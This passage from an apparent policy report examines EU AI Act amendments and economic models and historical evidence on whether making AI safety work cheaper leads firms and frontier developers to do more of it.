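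None of that saving goes to small firms, because the original Act already let them use simpler documentation. They gain more from another change, for which the Commission did not estimate a saving. The original Act let only firms with fewer than ten employees use a simplified quality management system. The amendments extend this to all small and medium-sized firms, unless they have partner or linked companies, which excludes subsidiaries of large groups. If simplification cut the €71,400 yearly cost of maintaining a quality system by a tenth for 7,000 firms, they would together save about €50 million a year, or 20 times the documentation saving. The actual amount depends on guidance the Commission has yet to write.

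A change to the rules on personal data makes it easier to test AI for bias, without removing any duty. To find out whether software marks down applicants from an ethnic minority, a tester may need to know which applicants belong to it, and data protection law normally forbids using that information. The original Act made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems. The amended version extends it to companies that use those systems and to makers of other AI, where strictly necessary. An employer can now use this information to test software it has bought. It may not pass the data to anyone else, so employers can share a method for testing bias but can't use this exception to pool their applicants' records.

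### The dispute over the later deadlines

Parliament approved the amendments in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The dispute over the delay had begun in the Commission's consultations the year before, when businesses of all sizes said they couldn't prepare properly without standards, guidance and working national authorities. Consumer groups and some standards bodies replied that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

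The businesses' case is strongest where a firm needs something only others can provide. A maker of facial recognition software may need an outside body to examine its product. If its country hasn't approved such a body in time, the firm must pay one abroad or stay off the market, even if its product is safe. Many countries missed their August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that run this system.

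That argument is weaker for work a firm can do by itself. Without a European standard, the maker of CV-sorting software can still test whether its product gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, and can let a recruiter overrule a ranking. Lawmakers postponed these duties along with the rest.

The consumer groups are right that the delay penalises firms that prepared early. At €71,400 a year, running a quality system for the extra 16 months costs €95,200, which a rival that waited can avoid. The early firm may win customers who care about safety, but it is at a disadvantage on price because the law does not require its rivals to bear the same cost during the delay. It also had little notice of the change. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the publication date as 24 July 2026, nine days before the duties would have applied.

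In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) criticises the amendments from the opposite side. Raposo thinks the Act regulates too much and imposes too many requirements on high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". That description largely fits the high-risk requirements, most of which will apply in full after the delay, but the simpler quality system and the new exception for bias testing could make a practical difference to small firms.

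The Commission had proposed starting the duties some months after it confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or on final dates if they never were. Lawmakers dropped this link and kept only the final dates, so firms can now plan around them. The change also removes an incentive to write the standards slowly, since companies send many of the people who write them and could have postponed their own duties that way under the proposal. However, if the remaining standards are late again, firms will have the same reason to ask for another delay.

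The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system that reaches the market before its deadline doesn't have to meet the new duties until its maker significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The maker of CV-sorting software could launch in November 2027 and keep selling the same version to private employers for years. Most software changes too often for the exemption to last that long, but a firm that wants to keep it has a reason to put off a redesign, even one that would make its rankings fairer.

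## What economic models predict when safety becomes cheaper

Economists have modelled three things a firm can do when safety work becomes cheaper: do more of it, keep the savings, or spend them on making its product more powerful. In a model of everyday accidents, such as chatbots giving bad advice, firms do more safety work but spend less on it. The exceptions are when the law already requires more than they would choose, or when somebody else does the work for them. In most models of a race to build the most capable AI, developers can offset some or all of the safety gain by moving faster.

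### A firm that pays for its own accidents

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes a provider that rents a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the model gives wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency may lose customers or pay a fine. Both the provider and the agency can make such mistakes rarer by collecting examples and training the model on them.

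The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. It bargains with each firm over the price of using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add.
4. The firms compete for customers.

In the third step, each firm wants to keep the sum of its accident costs and its safety spending as low as possible. Leaving out the provider's contribution for now, that sum is:

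Ab/k^β + λk

Here k is the amount of safety work and λ is the cost of one unit of it. Ab is the firm's stake in accidents, which combines how much a poorly trained model adds to its costs (b) with how much higher costs reduce its profit (A). The exponent β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as the firm does more work. The firm keeps going until one more unit would save only as much as it costs, which gives:

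k = (βAb/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Suppose that β = 1 and Ab = 400, and that a shared tool cuts the cost of a unit from 4 to 1.

| Cost of one unit | Units of safety work | Spending on safety | Accident costs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The firm does twice as much safety work but spends half as much on it, and its accident costs also halve. Anyone who judged the firm by its safety budget would wrongly think it had become less careful.

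Whether spending falls depends on the shape of the accident curve. Tsoy shows that firms still do more safety work under any curve on which each extra unit helps less than the one before, but they may also spend more. For example, if accident costs were 100 · e^(−k/10), cutting the unit cost from 8 to 2 would raise the firm's work from about 2 units to 16, and its spending from about 18 to 32. The prediction that firms do more safety work is therefore more reliable than the prediction that they spend less.

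Competition affects a firm's stake in two ways. A safer firm has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each firm does more safety work than would maximise the industry's total profit. But a firm with many rivals sells less, so it has less to lose. In Tsoy's formula, if the products are moderately similar and the market stays the same size, going from two firms to ten cuts each firm's stake by 56%. With β = 1, each firm then does about a third less safety work.

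### When the law requires more than the firm would choose

When the law requires a minimum level of safety, lowering the cost of safety may not increase the amount firms provide. Suppose the law requires 25 units, and inspectors catch every firm that does less. At a unit cost of 4, the firm spends 100. At a unit cost of 1, it spends 25. The lower cost saves the firm 75 but adds no safety, because the legal minimum is binding, meaning it is higher than the 20 units the firm would choose by itself even at the lower cost.

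With a lower requirement of 15 units, the firm does 15 units at a unit cost of 4 because it has to. If the unit cost falls to 1, it does 20 because that is cheapest for the firm, and the requirement no longer matters. To predict a discount's effect, a government therefore needs to know how far the legal requirement exceeds what firms would do anyway.

Cheaper safety work may still be a good result even if the firm only saves money. Tsoy warns that very strict rules could make firms give up the technology or drive the provider out of the market, and cheaper safety work makes both less likely. It also lets lawmakers require more of it. In the example, the 25 required units and the remaining accidents together cost the firm 116 before the discount. After the discount, lawmakers could require 112 units without making the firm worse off. But they would have to change the law, because the firm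 has no reason to go beyond 25 units voluntarily.

Economic models differ on the effects of weak safety rules. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety standard below what firms already meet changes nothing. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a weak rule can reduce safety. The earlier model has a single downstream firm, uses a different formula for safety costs, and does not directly account for competition or bargaining. Tsoy thinks these differences explain the contrasting results, so a weak rule is more likely to be harmless where several firms compete and can bargain over the price of the AI model.

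### When somebody else does part of the work

At a unit cost of 1, the firm wants 20 units of safety in total, regardless of who supplies them. If the provider's training supplies 8 units, the firm cuts its own work from 20 units to 12 and saves 8 in costs, and the product is exactly as safe as before. Economists call this effect crowding out. Total safety rises only once the provider supplies more than 20 units.

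The provider needs more than 8 examples to replace 8 of the firm's own, because its examples fit the firm's product less well. In the model, n examples from the provider are worth n^ρ of the firm's, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ = 0.5, the provider needs 64 examples to replace 8, and 400 to replace 20. But it collects them only once for all its customers, so using the provider may still be the cheaper way to reach the same level of safety.

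The provider in Tsoy's economic model is a company that charges for its AI model, so applying this result to free public tools extends the analysis. That seems reasonable for a tool, such as a finished filter, that replaces work a firm already does. A tool that makes each new test quicker to write, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, is more like a cut in the unit cost, and the economic model would then predict more testing.

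Crowding out should also be weaker for careless firms. If a firm would have done only 3 units by itself, a free supply of 8 raises its total to 8. The same free tool might therefore save careful firms money and make careless firms safer.

The effect of a free tool also depends on whether it deals with the same risk as the firm's own work. Tsoy extends the model to several kinds of accident, and the firm then decides about each kind separately. A free test for offensive language might lead the maker of CV-sorting software to drop its own, but in the model the free test would not affect the firm's work on bias.

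### Whose costs a subsidy has to lower

A government that wants more safety work could subsidise the provider or the firms that rent its AI model. In Tsoy's economic model, which one it should subsidise depends on who would do the last unit of work. The table applies Tsoy's formulas with β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and measures the provider's work by its value to each firm.

| Situation | Subsidy | Provider supplies | Each firm adds | Total |
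|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms add to the provider's work | None | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| | Halves the provider's costs | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| | Halves the firms' costs | 4 | 24.3 | 28.3 |
| Provider does everything | None | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| | Halves the provider's costs | 37.8 | 0 | 37.8 |
| | Halves the firms' costs | 30 | 0 | 30 |

When firms do some of the safety work themselves, a subsidy to the provider changes who does the work but not the total. A subsidy to the firms raises the total, even though the provider cuts its own work from 8 units to 4. It cuts back because it can't charge as much for safety training that its customers can do cheaply themselves. When the provider does all the work, only a subsidy to the provider raises the total. Even if their costs were halved, the firms would want only 28.3 units, and the provider already supplies 30.

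There is still a case for helping the provider in the first situation, because it receives only part of what its customers gain from its safety training. If it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it supplies 8 units, although 16 would maximize the industry's profit. A subsidy could correct this, and Tsoy suggests recovering part of the money by taxing the companies that benefit. The benefit in this case would be the same safety at a lower cost.

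A fine can have the same effect on safety as a discount. If fines quadrupled the firm's stake from 400 to 1,600, the firm would do 20 units of safety work at the original unit cost of 4, just as it does when the unit cost falls to 1, but it would spend 80 on safety instead of 20. Fines need no public money, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies have the opposite advantages and drawbacks.

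Fines also make firms take account of the harm they do to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on people outside the company, which weakens its reason to prevent them. Suppose accidents cost society as a whole four times as much as they cost the firm. At a unit cost of 4, the firm does 10 units, but 20 would be best for society. At a unit cost of 1, the firm does 20, but 40 would be best. Cheaper safety halves the remaining harm, but the firm still does only half of what would be best for society.

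Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risk. It covers errors that gradually become rarer with more training, and a company's lost customers and fines are a poor measure of a disaster that could kill thousands of people. It also assumes that extra safety work never makes the product worse, meaning there is no safety tax. Both assumptions may be acceptable for a travel agency's chatbot but are much less so for a frontier developer, which could lose its lead by slowing down.

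### Cheaper computing in a race

In the race model by Jensen and colleagues, each developer buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. The more capable its system is compared with its rivals', the more likely it is to win a fixed prize. A disaster cancels the prize and harms every developer.

The level of safety, s, follows the formula for the safety tax given earlier. In this model, s stands for the odds that a developer causes no disaster, so s = 3 means odds of three to one, or a 75% chance. Performance also grows with computing:

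p = B · Xₚ^β

Here Xₚ is the computing power spent on performance and B is a constant. This β measures how quickly performance grows with computing, and is unrelated to the β in Tsoy's model. Putting the two formulas together, with Xₛ for the computing power spent on safety, gives:

s = (A/B^θ) · Xₛ^α · Xₚ^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies its computing for safety and its computing for performance by c, safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.5, the exponent is −0.25, so safety falls to about 0.84 of its earlier level when both amounts double. If the odds that the developer causes no disaster were 3 to 1, they fall to about 2.5 to 1, which lowers the chance of no disaster from 75% to 72%. With two such developers, the chance that neither causes one falls from 56% to 51%. To keep safety constant while doubling its computing for performance, a developer would have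 to multiply its computing for safety by about 2.8.

Real developers wouldn't have to double both amounts, so Jensen and colleagues also worked out what developers would choose when computing becomes cheaper. For identical developers, they found that a lower price reduces safety whenever θ > α/β. In the example, α/β is 1 and θ is 1.5, so cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely. If θ were 0.5, it would make one less likely. They checked this pattern numerically for many sets of values but did not prove it. The real values are uncertain, and the researchers note that much less is known about how safety grows with computing than about how performance does.

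Cheaper computing lowers the cost of running safety tests, but it also lowers the cost of training a more dangerous model, because developers can use the same chips for both. A free test for dangerous abilities, by contrast, directly lowers only the cost of safety work.

Even help reserved for safety can free up a developer's own resources for performance. Suppose a developer has 1,000 units of computing and uses 100 of them for safety. A government then gives it another 100 for safety research only. If the developer adds these to its own 100, safety rises by about 41% in this example. But it could use the government's units for its existing safety research and move its own 100 to performance. Safety would then fall by about 8%, even though the developer had followed the rules. To prevent this, the government would have to check the developer's total safety work, not just how it used the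 extra units.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that outsiders struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable. In Gan's model, a single developer must take any extra computing for safety from its customers or from capability research, so more safety work means worse service or a later product. This applies even to free tests, because they run on chips the developer could use for something else.

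### Subsidising one developer

A government could also help just one developer in the race. Jensen and colleagues tested this by giving one of two developers cheaper computing.

| Who gets cheaper computing | Effect on safety | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Either developer, with a very large subsidy | Risk of disaster falls towards zero | Disaster is costly to the developers, the prize is fixed, and the rival can no longer compete |
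| The one that is better at raising performance | Better than helping its rival if safety is much harder for capable systems, worse if it isn't | Each developer can cause a disaster |
| The one that thinks safety is much harder to achieve | Better than helping its rival | Only the winner can cause a disaster |
| The one that expects a disaster to cost it more | Often worse than helping its rival | Many of the values tested |

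A very large subsidy works because the favoured developer no longer has to worry about losing to a rival and can use its cheap computing for safety. Smaller subsidies can increase the risk. If the developer would profit from a more capable system even if it had no rival, a very large subsidy may not remove the risk either.

When safety becomes much harder as systems improve, helping either developer does harm, although helping the more productive one does less harm than helping its rival. A subsidy that helps a weaker developer catch up then tends to backfire, because a close race gives both developers a reason to cut corners on safety.

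If the developer that fears disaster most gets a safety subsidy, its rival falls behind and may cut safety to keep up. The cautious developer may not be able to offset this by being safer itself. If the less cautious developer gets the subsidy instead, it has less need to take risks, and the cautious one is still reluctant to take them.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this mechanism. Pairs of people competed by choosing safe or unsafe steps. Unsafe steps paid more and moved a player forward faster, but raised that player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. Players chose unsafe steps more often when they fell behind. People playing a game for money may not behave like companies, but the result gives some reason to doubt that a subsidy affects only the developer that receives it.

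### Using a safety gain to go faster

Developers may also respond to better safety by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* illustrates this with a puzzle in which researchers find a cheap way to make many AI systems safe and tell every company about it, but several years later the systems in use are just as dangerous as before.

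This happens because each company can now build a more powerful system for the same risk, and will fall behind if it doesn't. In the formula from Jensen and colleagues, a breakthrough that doubles A, the productivity of safety work, also doubles safety if performance stays the same. But with θ = 1.5, a developer that raises performance by just 59% without doing more safety work loses the whole safety gain.

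*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, the group's online tool based on a model by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), also shows when a breakthrough reduces risk. A developer that is already building the most powerful system it can cannot turn extra safety into extra performance, so cheaper safety works best on the most reckless developers. A developer that had been holding back because of the danger may speed up, and then only a large improvement is certain to make the world safer. Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely in practice that a breakthrough would raise the total risk.

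*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft about rival states, finds that small safety improvements can raise the risk of a shared disaster by leading a state to use a version of a technology that it had considered too dangerous. Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they were already willing to use the dangerous version. The paper distinguishes this effect, called risk compensation, from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because somebody else will bear the harm. For example, a better filter could cause risk compensation, while a law that shields a company from lawsuits could cause moral hazard.

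How much of a safety gain developers would use up is an open question, but Gan (2026) estimates it in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models three developers racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, they put half of their computing into making AI more capable and 5% into safety, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%, an assumption taken from another group's example. Gan then makes safety research more productive.

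| Productivity of safety research | Risk if developers keep the same pace | Share of computing they put into capability | Risk at the new pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice | 32% | 95%, the most possible | 44% |

The developers speed up because each month of delay now removes less risk. This cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain, so most of it remains. The result is less alarming than the puzzle, but it doesn't show whether developers would choose to do more or less safety research as that research improves, because Gan fixes the share of computing for safety at 5%.

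Gan also tests a rule that every developer must put 25% of its computing into safety. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, while the developers move all their remaining computing into capability. Adding a common limit on capability research would cut the risk to about 4%. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that calls for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, such audits could reduce the risk by improving safety work, but developers would still have as much to gain from racing.

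### When faster safety research slows the race

Better safety research can also make developers slow down. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances steadily in the background. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once either firm's AI gets ahead of safety research. The firms can race at full speed or hold back to the speed of safety research, which the paper calls pacing.

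In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is the same however far ahead of safety research the firms are. Two equal firms then earn more in the long run by both pacing than by both racing if:

h ≥ (1 − g) · c

Here h is the yearly risk of disaster once the firms are ahead of safety research, c is how fast their profits grow when both race, and g is the pace of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If profits grow by 5% a year and safety research moves at a fifth of top speed, pacing is better once the yearly risk reaches 4%. If safety research moves at four fifths of top speed, a risk of 1% is enough, because the firms give up less profit growth by waiting for it.

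Each firm may still race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that, over a middle range of risk, both pacing and racing are stable outcomes. Even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing remains stable if the risk is low enough.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Gan less than they appear to. They find that a safety improvement favours pacing if it lets firms build more capable systems without any danger, and racing if it reduces the danger of running ahead of what researchers understand. In Gan's model, better safety research lowers the danger at every level but never removes it, so it mainly encourages racing. A method that proves certain systems safe could therefore slow a race, while a filter that catches a few more dangerous answers could speed it up.

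Other models differ on whether developers spend more on safety when they have more resources. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a more capable developer will do so if each further gain in capability is worth less to it than the last. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing can have the opposite effect, because developers in their model must outperform rivals who also have more computing. Redwood Research accepts that the effect it describes weakens as discoveries spread between companies. That effect seems more likely to apply to a developer with a secure lead than to one of several close rivals.

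*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that giving each firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most mental work, but that the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on market size. Firms can expect to gain from building AGI if the market is below a critical size, while in larger markets they race even though they expect to lose on average. The effect of extra resources on risk reverses at this critical size, so the same subsidy could help in one market and do harm in another, even with identical technology.

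The effect of cheaper safety on launch dates is also uncertain. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may release AI too early when being first brings a large advantage, especially if their technologies are similar. But firms may also wait too long, hoping to learn from their rivals' mistakes. Shared test results could reduce these delays if firms can learn what they need before a rival launches. They would do less to prevent early releases, because a firm that rushes to be first already knows it is taking a risk.

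Cheaper audits could slow a race even if they don't make safety work cheaper. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until they release them, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a large lead before its rival reacts. An auditor that sees a developer's internal models could shorten that delay, but only if the rival learns what the auditor finds.

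## Whether firms do more when safety becomes cheaper

The models' predictions differ partly because no published study appears to have compared how much safety work AI firms did before and after its cost fell. Officials have asked firms what they find difficult, and a few companies have described what happened after they adopted a new tool. Better evidence comes from other fields, where firms received free energy audits, grants for safer equipment, tax relief for research or free encryption for their websites. Many firms did more with this help, but firms left much of the free help unused.

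### The nearest evidence from AI firms

The messaging app Kyodo's switch to ROOST's free review software comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. Kyodo's team reported more cases after the switch, but probably more because of automatic reporting than cheaper hosting, and this is only one firm.

Anthropic cut the computing cost of its filters to about 1%, but it was already filtering requests, so its experience doesn't show whether a firm without a filter would install one at that cost.

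Figures on how many people use a free tool also don't show whether firms are doing more safety work. A firm that downloads the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect may be doing more because it is testing its product for the first time, or it may just be replacing a tool it wrote itself.

Even a firm's own records would be hard to interpret. Suppose a developer ran 50 safety tests in 2024 and 200 in 2026. Tests became cheaper over those two years, but models also became more dangerous and California began requiring safety frameworks. To find out how much of the increase came from the lower price, researchers would need similar developers that faced the same risks and laws but still paid the old price.

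### What firms say holds them back

When the European Commission asked firms about the AI Act, they complained more about uncertainty than about money. The answers below come from its survey of early adopters and from a separate panel of small and medium-sized firms.

| Who answered | Difficulty | Share naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Early adopters | Unclear requirements or missing guidance | 75% |
| | Supervision split between several authorities, once the Act applies | 57% |
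| | Late standards | 52.5% |
| Small and medium-sized firms | Unsure what the law covers and which rules apply | 30% |
| | Getting hold of standards, guidance or tools | 18% |
| | Unsure which authority is responsible | 13% |
| | Limited resources | 12% |
| | Bureaucracy or duplicated duties | 8% |

Obstacles ranked similarly in the Commission's public consultation that year. Among companies developing AI, 62 named a lack of standards, guidance or tools as an obstacle, and 52 named uncertainty about the Act's scope. Organisations using AI gave the same two answers most often, with 69 and 57 replies respectively.

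Most early adopters wanted a single platform for guidance, and a website would cost far less than paying for every firm's tests. Their preference suggests that cheaper tests alone wouldn't address the most common complaint.

These percentages describe few companies. The early adopters' figures are consistent with 40 companies answering the question, 30 of them citing unclear requirements and 21 citing late standards. These companies had also volunteered to prepare early, so they were probably more willing than most firms to do the work.

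Money may matter more than the low figure for limited resources suggests. A small firm that doesn't know which rules apply has to pay a lawyer to find out, so it may describe a shortage of money as a shortage of guidance. But the answers suggest that firms were thinking mainly about how to comply with a law. If the same managers had been asked what stops them from making their products safer, they might have mentioned launch dates, missing skills or customers who don't care.

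### Why removing a barrier may change little

A firm can name a real barrier and still do nothing when it is removed, because another barrier remains. Suppose a maker of CV-sorting software correctly says that it doesn't test for bias because a test costs too much. If somebody then offers it a free test, the firm still needs an engineer who can correct the rankings and a reason to delay other work while the engineer does so.

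Clearer rules can reduce safety work. Some firms that are unsure whether their product is high-risk probably test it as a precaution. If such a firm learns from guidance that the heavy duties for high-risk products don't apply, it may stop this extra testing, which saves money and still complies with the law.

The Act's duty to train staff shows how removing a barrier could save firms money without adding any safety. The early adopters who spent extra because the duty was unclear were already training staff before it began. Clear guidance could have spared them this expense, but they had no particular reason to spend the savings on better training.

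Companies that wanted later deadlines also had a reason to emphasize that standards were late. Even if every complaint was sincere, a survey can't show how many of the 21 companies that cited late standards would have started testing sooner if the standards had arrived on time.

### When the advice is free

A US program for factories has tested, on a large scale, what happens when one barrier falls. Since 1976, the US Department of Energy has funded free energy audits at small and medium-sized factories. A team of engineering students and teachers reads the factory's energy bills, tours the site and recommends specific projects, such as better lighting or a more efficient motor. Six to nine months later, the team phones to ask which projects the factory has carried out.

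*Information programs for technology adoption* (Anderson and Newell, 2004) studied the results at 9,034 factories between 1981 and 2000. The teams recommended 38,920 projects, which on average would cost $7,400, save about $5,600 a year and repay their cost in 1.3 years. The factories carried out 53% of the projects.

Cost made a fairly small difference. Anderson and Newell estimate that halving the cost of an average project would raise the chance that a factory carries it out by about six percentage points, while doubling the yearly savings would raise it by about four. This gives some support to lowering a firm's upfront costs rather than promising it a later benefit, such as a lower insurance premium.

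Factories turned down about 30% of projects that would have repaid their cost almost immediately, yet accepted about 30% of projects that needed nine years to do so. Something other than the estimated costs and savings must have influenced these decisions.

This is probably partly because the estimates left out some costs. Changes to daily operations, such as new work schedules, cost only $2,600 on average and usually paid for themselves within a year, yet factories made only half of them. Anderson and Newell suggest that such changes may have required a temporary shutdown. A free safety test that delays a product launch has the same kind of hidden cost.

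The teams also asked why factories had rejected projects. For 27% of the rejected projects with a recorded reason, the factory said it was still considering the idea. About 7% were rejected because the initial cost was too high, another 7% because the factory lacked staff to analyse or carry them out, and a further 7% because it lacked the cash. Anderson and Newell sorted the answers into economic, institutional and financing reasons, but most answers fitted more than one group, so as many as 93% of the rejections could have been economic and as many as 82% institutional. Managers' answers about a whole law should be even harder to interpret than these answers about one specific $7,400 project.

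Anderson and Newell can't say how many projects the factories would have carried out without an audit. Comments in the records suggest that routine maintenance would soon have led to a few of them anyway. Other comments describe plant managers who already knew about a good project and used the audit to persuade their superiors. A safety team at an AI company could use an outside audit in the same way, even if the auditor told it nothing new.

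The factories had asked for the audit, and every project was expected to lower their bills. An AI firm may lack both of these reasons to act. If the maker of CV-sorting software corrects an unfair ranking, most of the benefit goes to job applicants, who aren't its customers. Without a legal duty or pressure from employers, firms like this would probably act on fewer than half of an auditor's recommendations.

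### When somebody pays part of the bill

Ohio subsidised the safety measure itself. The state's workers' compensation insurer, which covers about two thirds of Ohio's workers, gave employers two to four dollars for every dollar they spent on safer equipment, up to $40,000 per grant. At the highest rate, an employer could buy a $50,000 machine for $10,000. About three quarters of the employers in the later study bought equipment that reduces physical strain, such as devices for lifting heavy loads.

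*The Effectiveness of Insurer-Supported Safety and Health Engineering Controls* (Wurzelbacher, Bertke and colleagues, 2014) compared injury claims at 468 employers during the two years before and the two years after they received insurer-supported safety equipment. Among workers affected by the equipment, the rate of claims fell by 66% and the cost of claims per worker by 81%, beyond the general decline in claims over the period. The rate among other workers at the same employers hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the fall came from a general improvement in safety at these employers.

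The true effect is probably smaller than 66%, because the study had no comparison group of similar employers without grants. For most of the period, employers could apply only if they had recently had at least one injury that the equipment might have prevented, so some may have applied after an unlucky spell. A workshop that averages one injury a year but has three in 2005 will probably have fewer in 2007 even without new equipment, an effect called regression to the mean. Wurzelbacher and colleagues reply that claims kept falling through the second year after installation, which is hard to explain by regression to the mean. That is a good reason to think the equipment helped, though it doesn't show by how much.

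The study also doesn't show that the grants caused firms to buy more equipment. An employer that had already planned to buy a lifting device could have taken the grant, saved most of the price and had the same fall in injuries. The insurer may still see this as a success, but a government subsidising AI safety in the same situation would be paying for work that firms already planned to do.

Only eight of the employers bought ventilation equipment, and the cost of their claims rose after they installed it. Wurzelbacher and colleagues don't conclude that the equipment failed, because damage from bad air rarely leads to a claim within two years. Reported incidents would be a similarly poor measure of a subsidy for AI safeguards. Officials might see fewer abusive chatbot replies within months, but they could learn almost nothing about protection against a rare disaster.

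The grants were popular with employers. According to the CDC, the American public health agency, the insurer quadrupled the programme's yearly budget in 2014, and more than 2,500 employers have since received $75 million. The insurer could afford to be generous because it pays for the injuries that the equipment prevents and has little competition. Wurzelbacher and colleagues note that a commercial insurer might pay for a machine and then lose the customer a year later, and they suggest a contract that requires departing customers to repay the grant. Companies that insure AI systems would need a similar arrangement before they paid for a client's safeguards.

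British tax relief for research gives better evidence on whether firms do more than they would have done anyway. Small and medium-sized companies could deduct more of their research costs from their taxable profits than large ones could. In 2008, the government raised the asset limit for the larger deduction from €43 million to €86 million. The larger deduction was then available to companies just under the new limit but not to nearly identical companies just over it.

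Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared firms on either side of the new limit, based on their assets in 2007, when few had any reason to adjust their size to qualify. They estimated that the change made research about a fifth cheaper for newly eligible firms. Over the next three years, firms just below the limit spent £63,387 a year more on research than firms just above it. Average research spending before the change had been £73,977. Firms just below the limit also filed about 76% more patents, and this effect lasted for up to seven years.

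Most firms near the limit did no research, so a small group accounts for these large averages. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues still found the effect with several methods, and saw no similar jump at most of the other size limits they tried. They estimate that the whole scheme produced about $2 of private research for every $1 of tax relief. The accident model described earlier predicts a weaker response for safety, because in that model firms do more safety work but spend less on it.

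The response was strongest among firms that were short of cash. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023), the later published version, attributes the large effects to these firms, which had promising research projects they couldn't pay for. A small AI company may likewise be unable to pay for a bias test or a new filter. A frontier developer with billions of dollars in funding probably isn't short of cash, so a tax credit might only reward it for safety research it had already planned.

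Firms can also relabel ordinary spending as research to qualify for a tax credit. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a study of Chinese firms in which about 30% of the extra research spending was relabelled. They could check for relabelling in Britain by counting patents, because the tax office didn't require firms to have any. Safety research has no equally convenient measure. A developer could describe almost any work that makes its model more reliable as safety research, and an inspector might find it hard to disagree. A tax credit for AI safety would therefore be easier to police if it covered specific purchases, such as an outside audit.

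### When safety becomes free and automatic

Website encryption became free and automatic within a few years. To encrypt its connections, a site needs a certificate, a digital file that lets a visitor's browser check that it has reached the right site. *No domain left behind* (Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues, 2016) reports that some sellers charged $80 a year for each certificate and left the owner to install it by hand. In 2015, the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began issuing certificates for free. Its software checks that the applicant controls the site, sets up the certificate and can renew it every 90 days.

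Within a year, about 4.3 million internet domains had a certificate from the service, and 98% of them were outside the million most popular. Aertsen and colleagues found that most of the Dutch sites they examined were at least two years old when they got their first certificate. The owners had probably gone without encryption for years, so the fact that they now added it is good evidence that cost and effort had held some of them back.

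Many of these owners never decided to use encryption. Three web hosting companies accounted for 47% of the domains because they had turned it on for their customers. A bakery with a site on WordPress.com, for example, could get encryption without knowing what a certificate was. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019), a paper by the service's founders, explains that automation greatly reduced the work of setting up encryption and the risk of mistakes. Makers of web server software and large hosting platforms built this automation into their products.

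The service's effect on the web as a whole is harder to judge. Let's Encrypt reports that the share of encrypted connections rose from below 30% to around 80% in about five years and has stayed there since. ISRG (2025), the non-profit behind the service, puts the share at launch at 39% and accepts that it can't claim all the credit for the increase. In 2013, leaked documents revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and large technology companies responded by encrypting much more of their traffic.

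In 2016, more than half of the pages that people loaded in Firefox and Chrome were already encrypted, but only about 2% of domains used Let's Encrypt, and few of those were popular. Most of the rise up to that point must therefore have come from big sites, which could easily afford $80. The free service probably mattered most for small sites that had not yet adopted encryption.

Many website owners didn't fully set up encryption even when certificates were free. When Aertsen and colleagues checked 25,000 web addresses with valid certificates, 63% were using them. *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016), by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, found that only 54% of domains used the certificates issued for them. The true shares are probably somewhat higher, because owners can use certificates for email or on private networks, where a scan of public websites wouldn't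 find them. Still, some sites had no working encryption, and others had set it up incorrectly.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers also found early signs that criminals were using free certificates on sites that spread malicious software or imitated other sites' addresses. The certificates worked as intended, since they only confirm who controls an address, but a visitor could mistake encryption for a sign that the site was honest. A free AI safety test could mislead customers in the same way if a careless firm displayed the result as proof that its whole product was safe.

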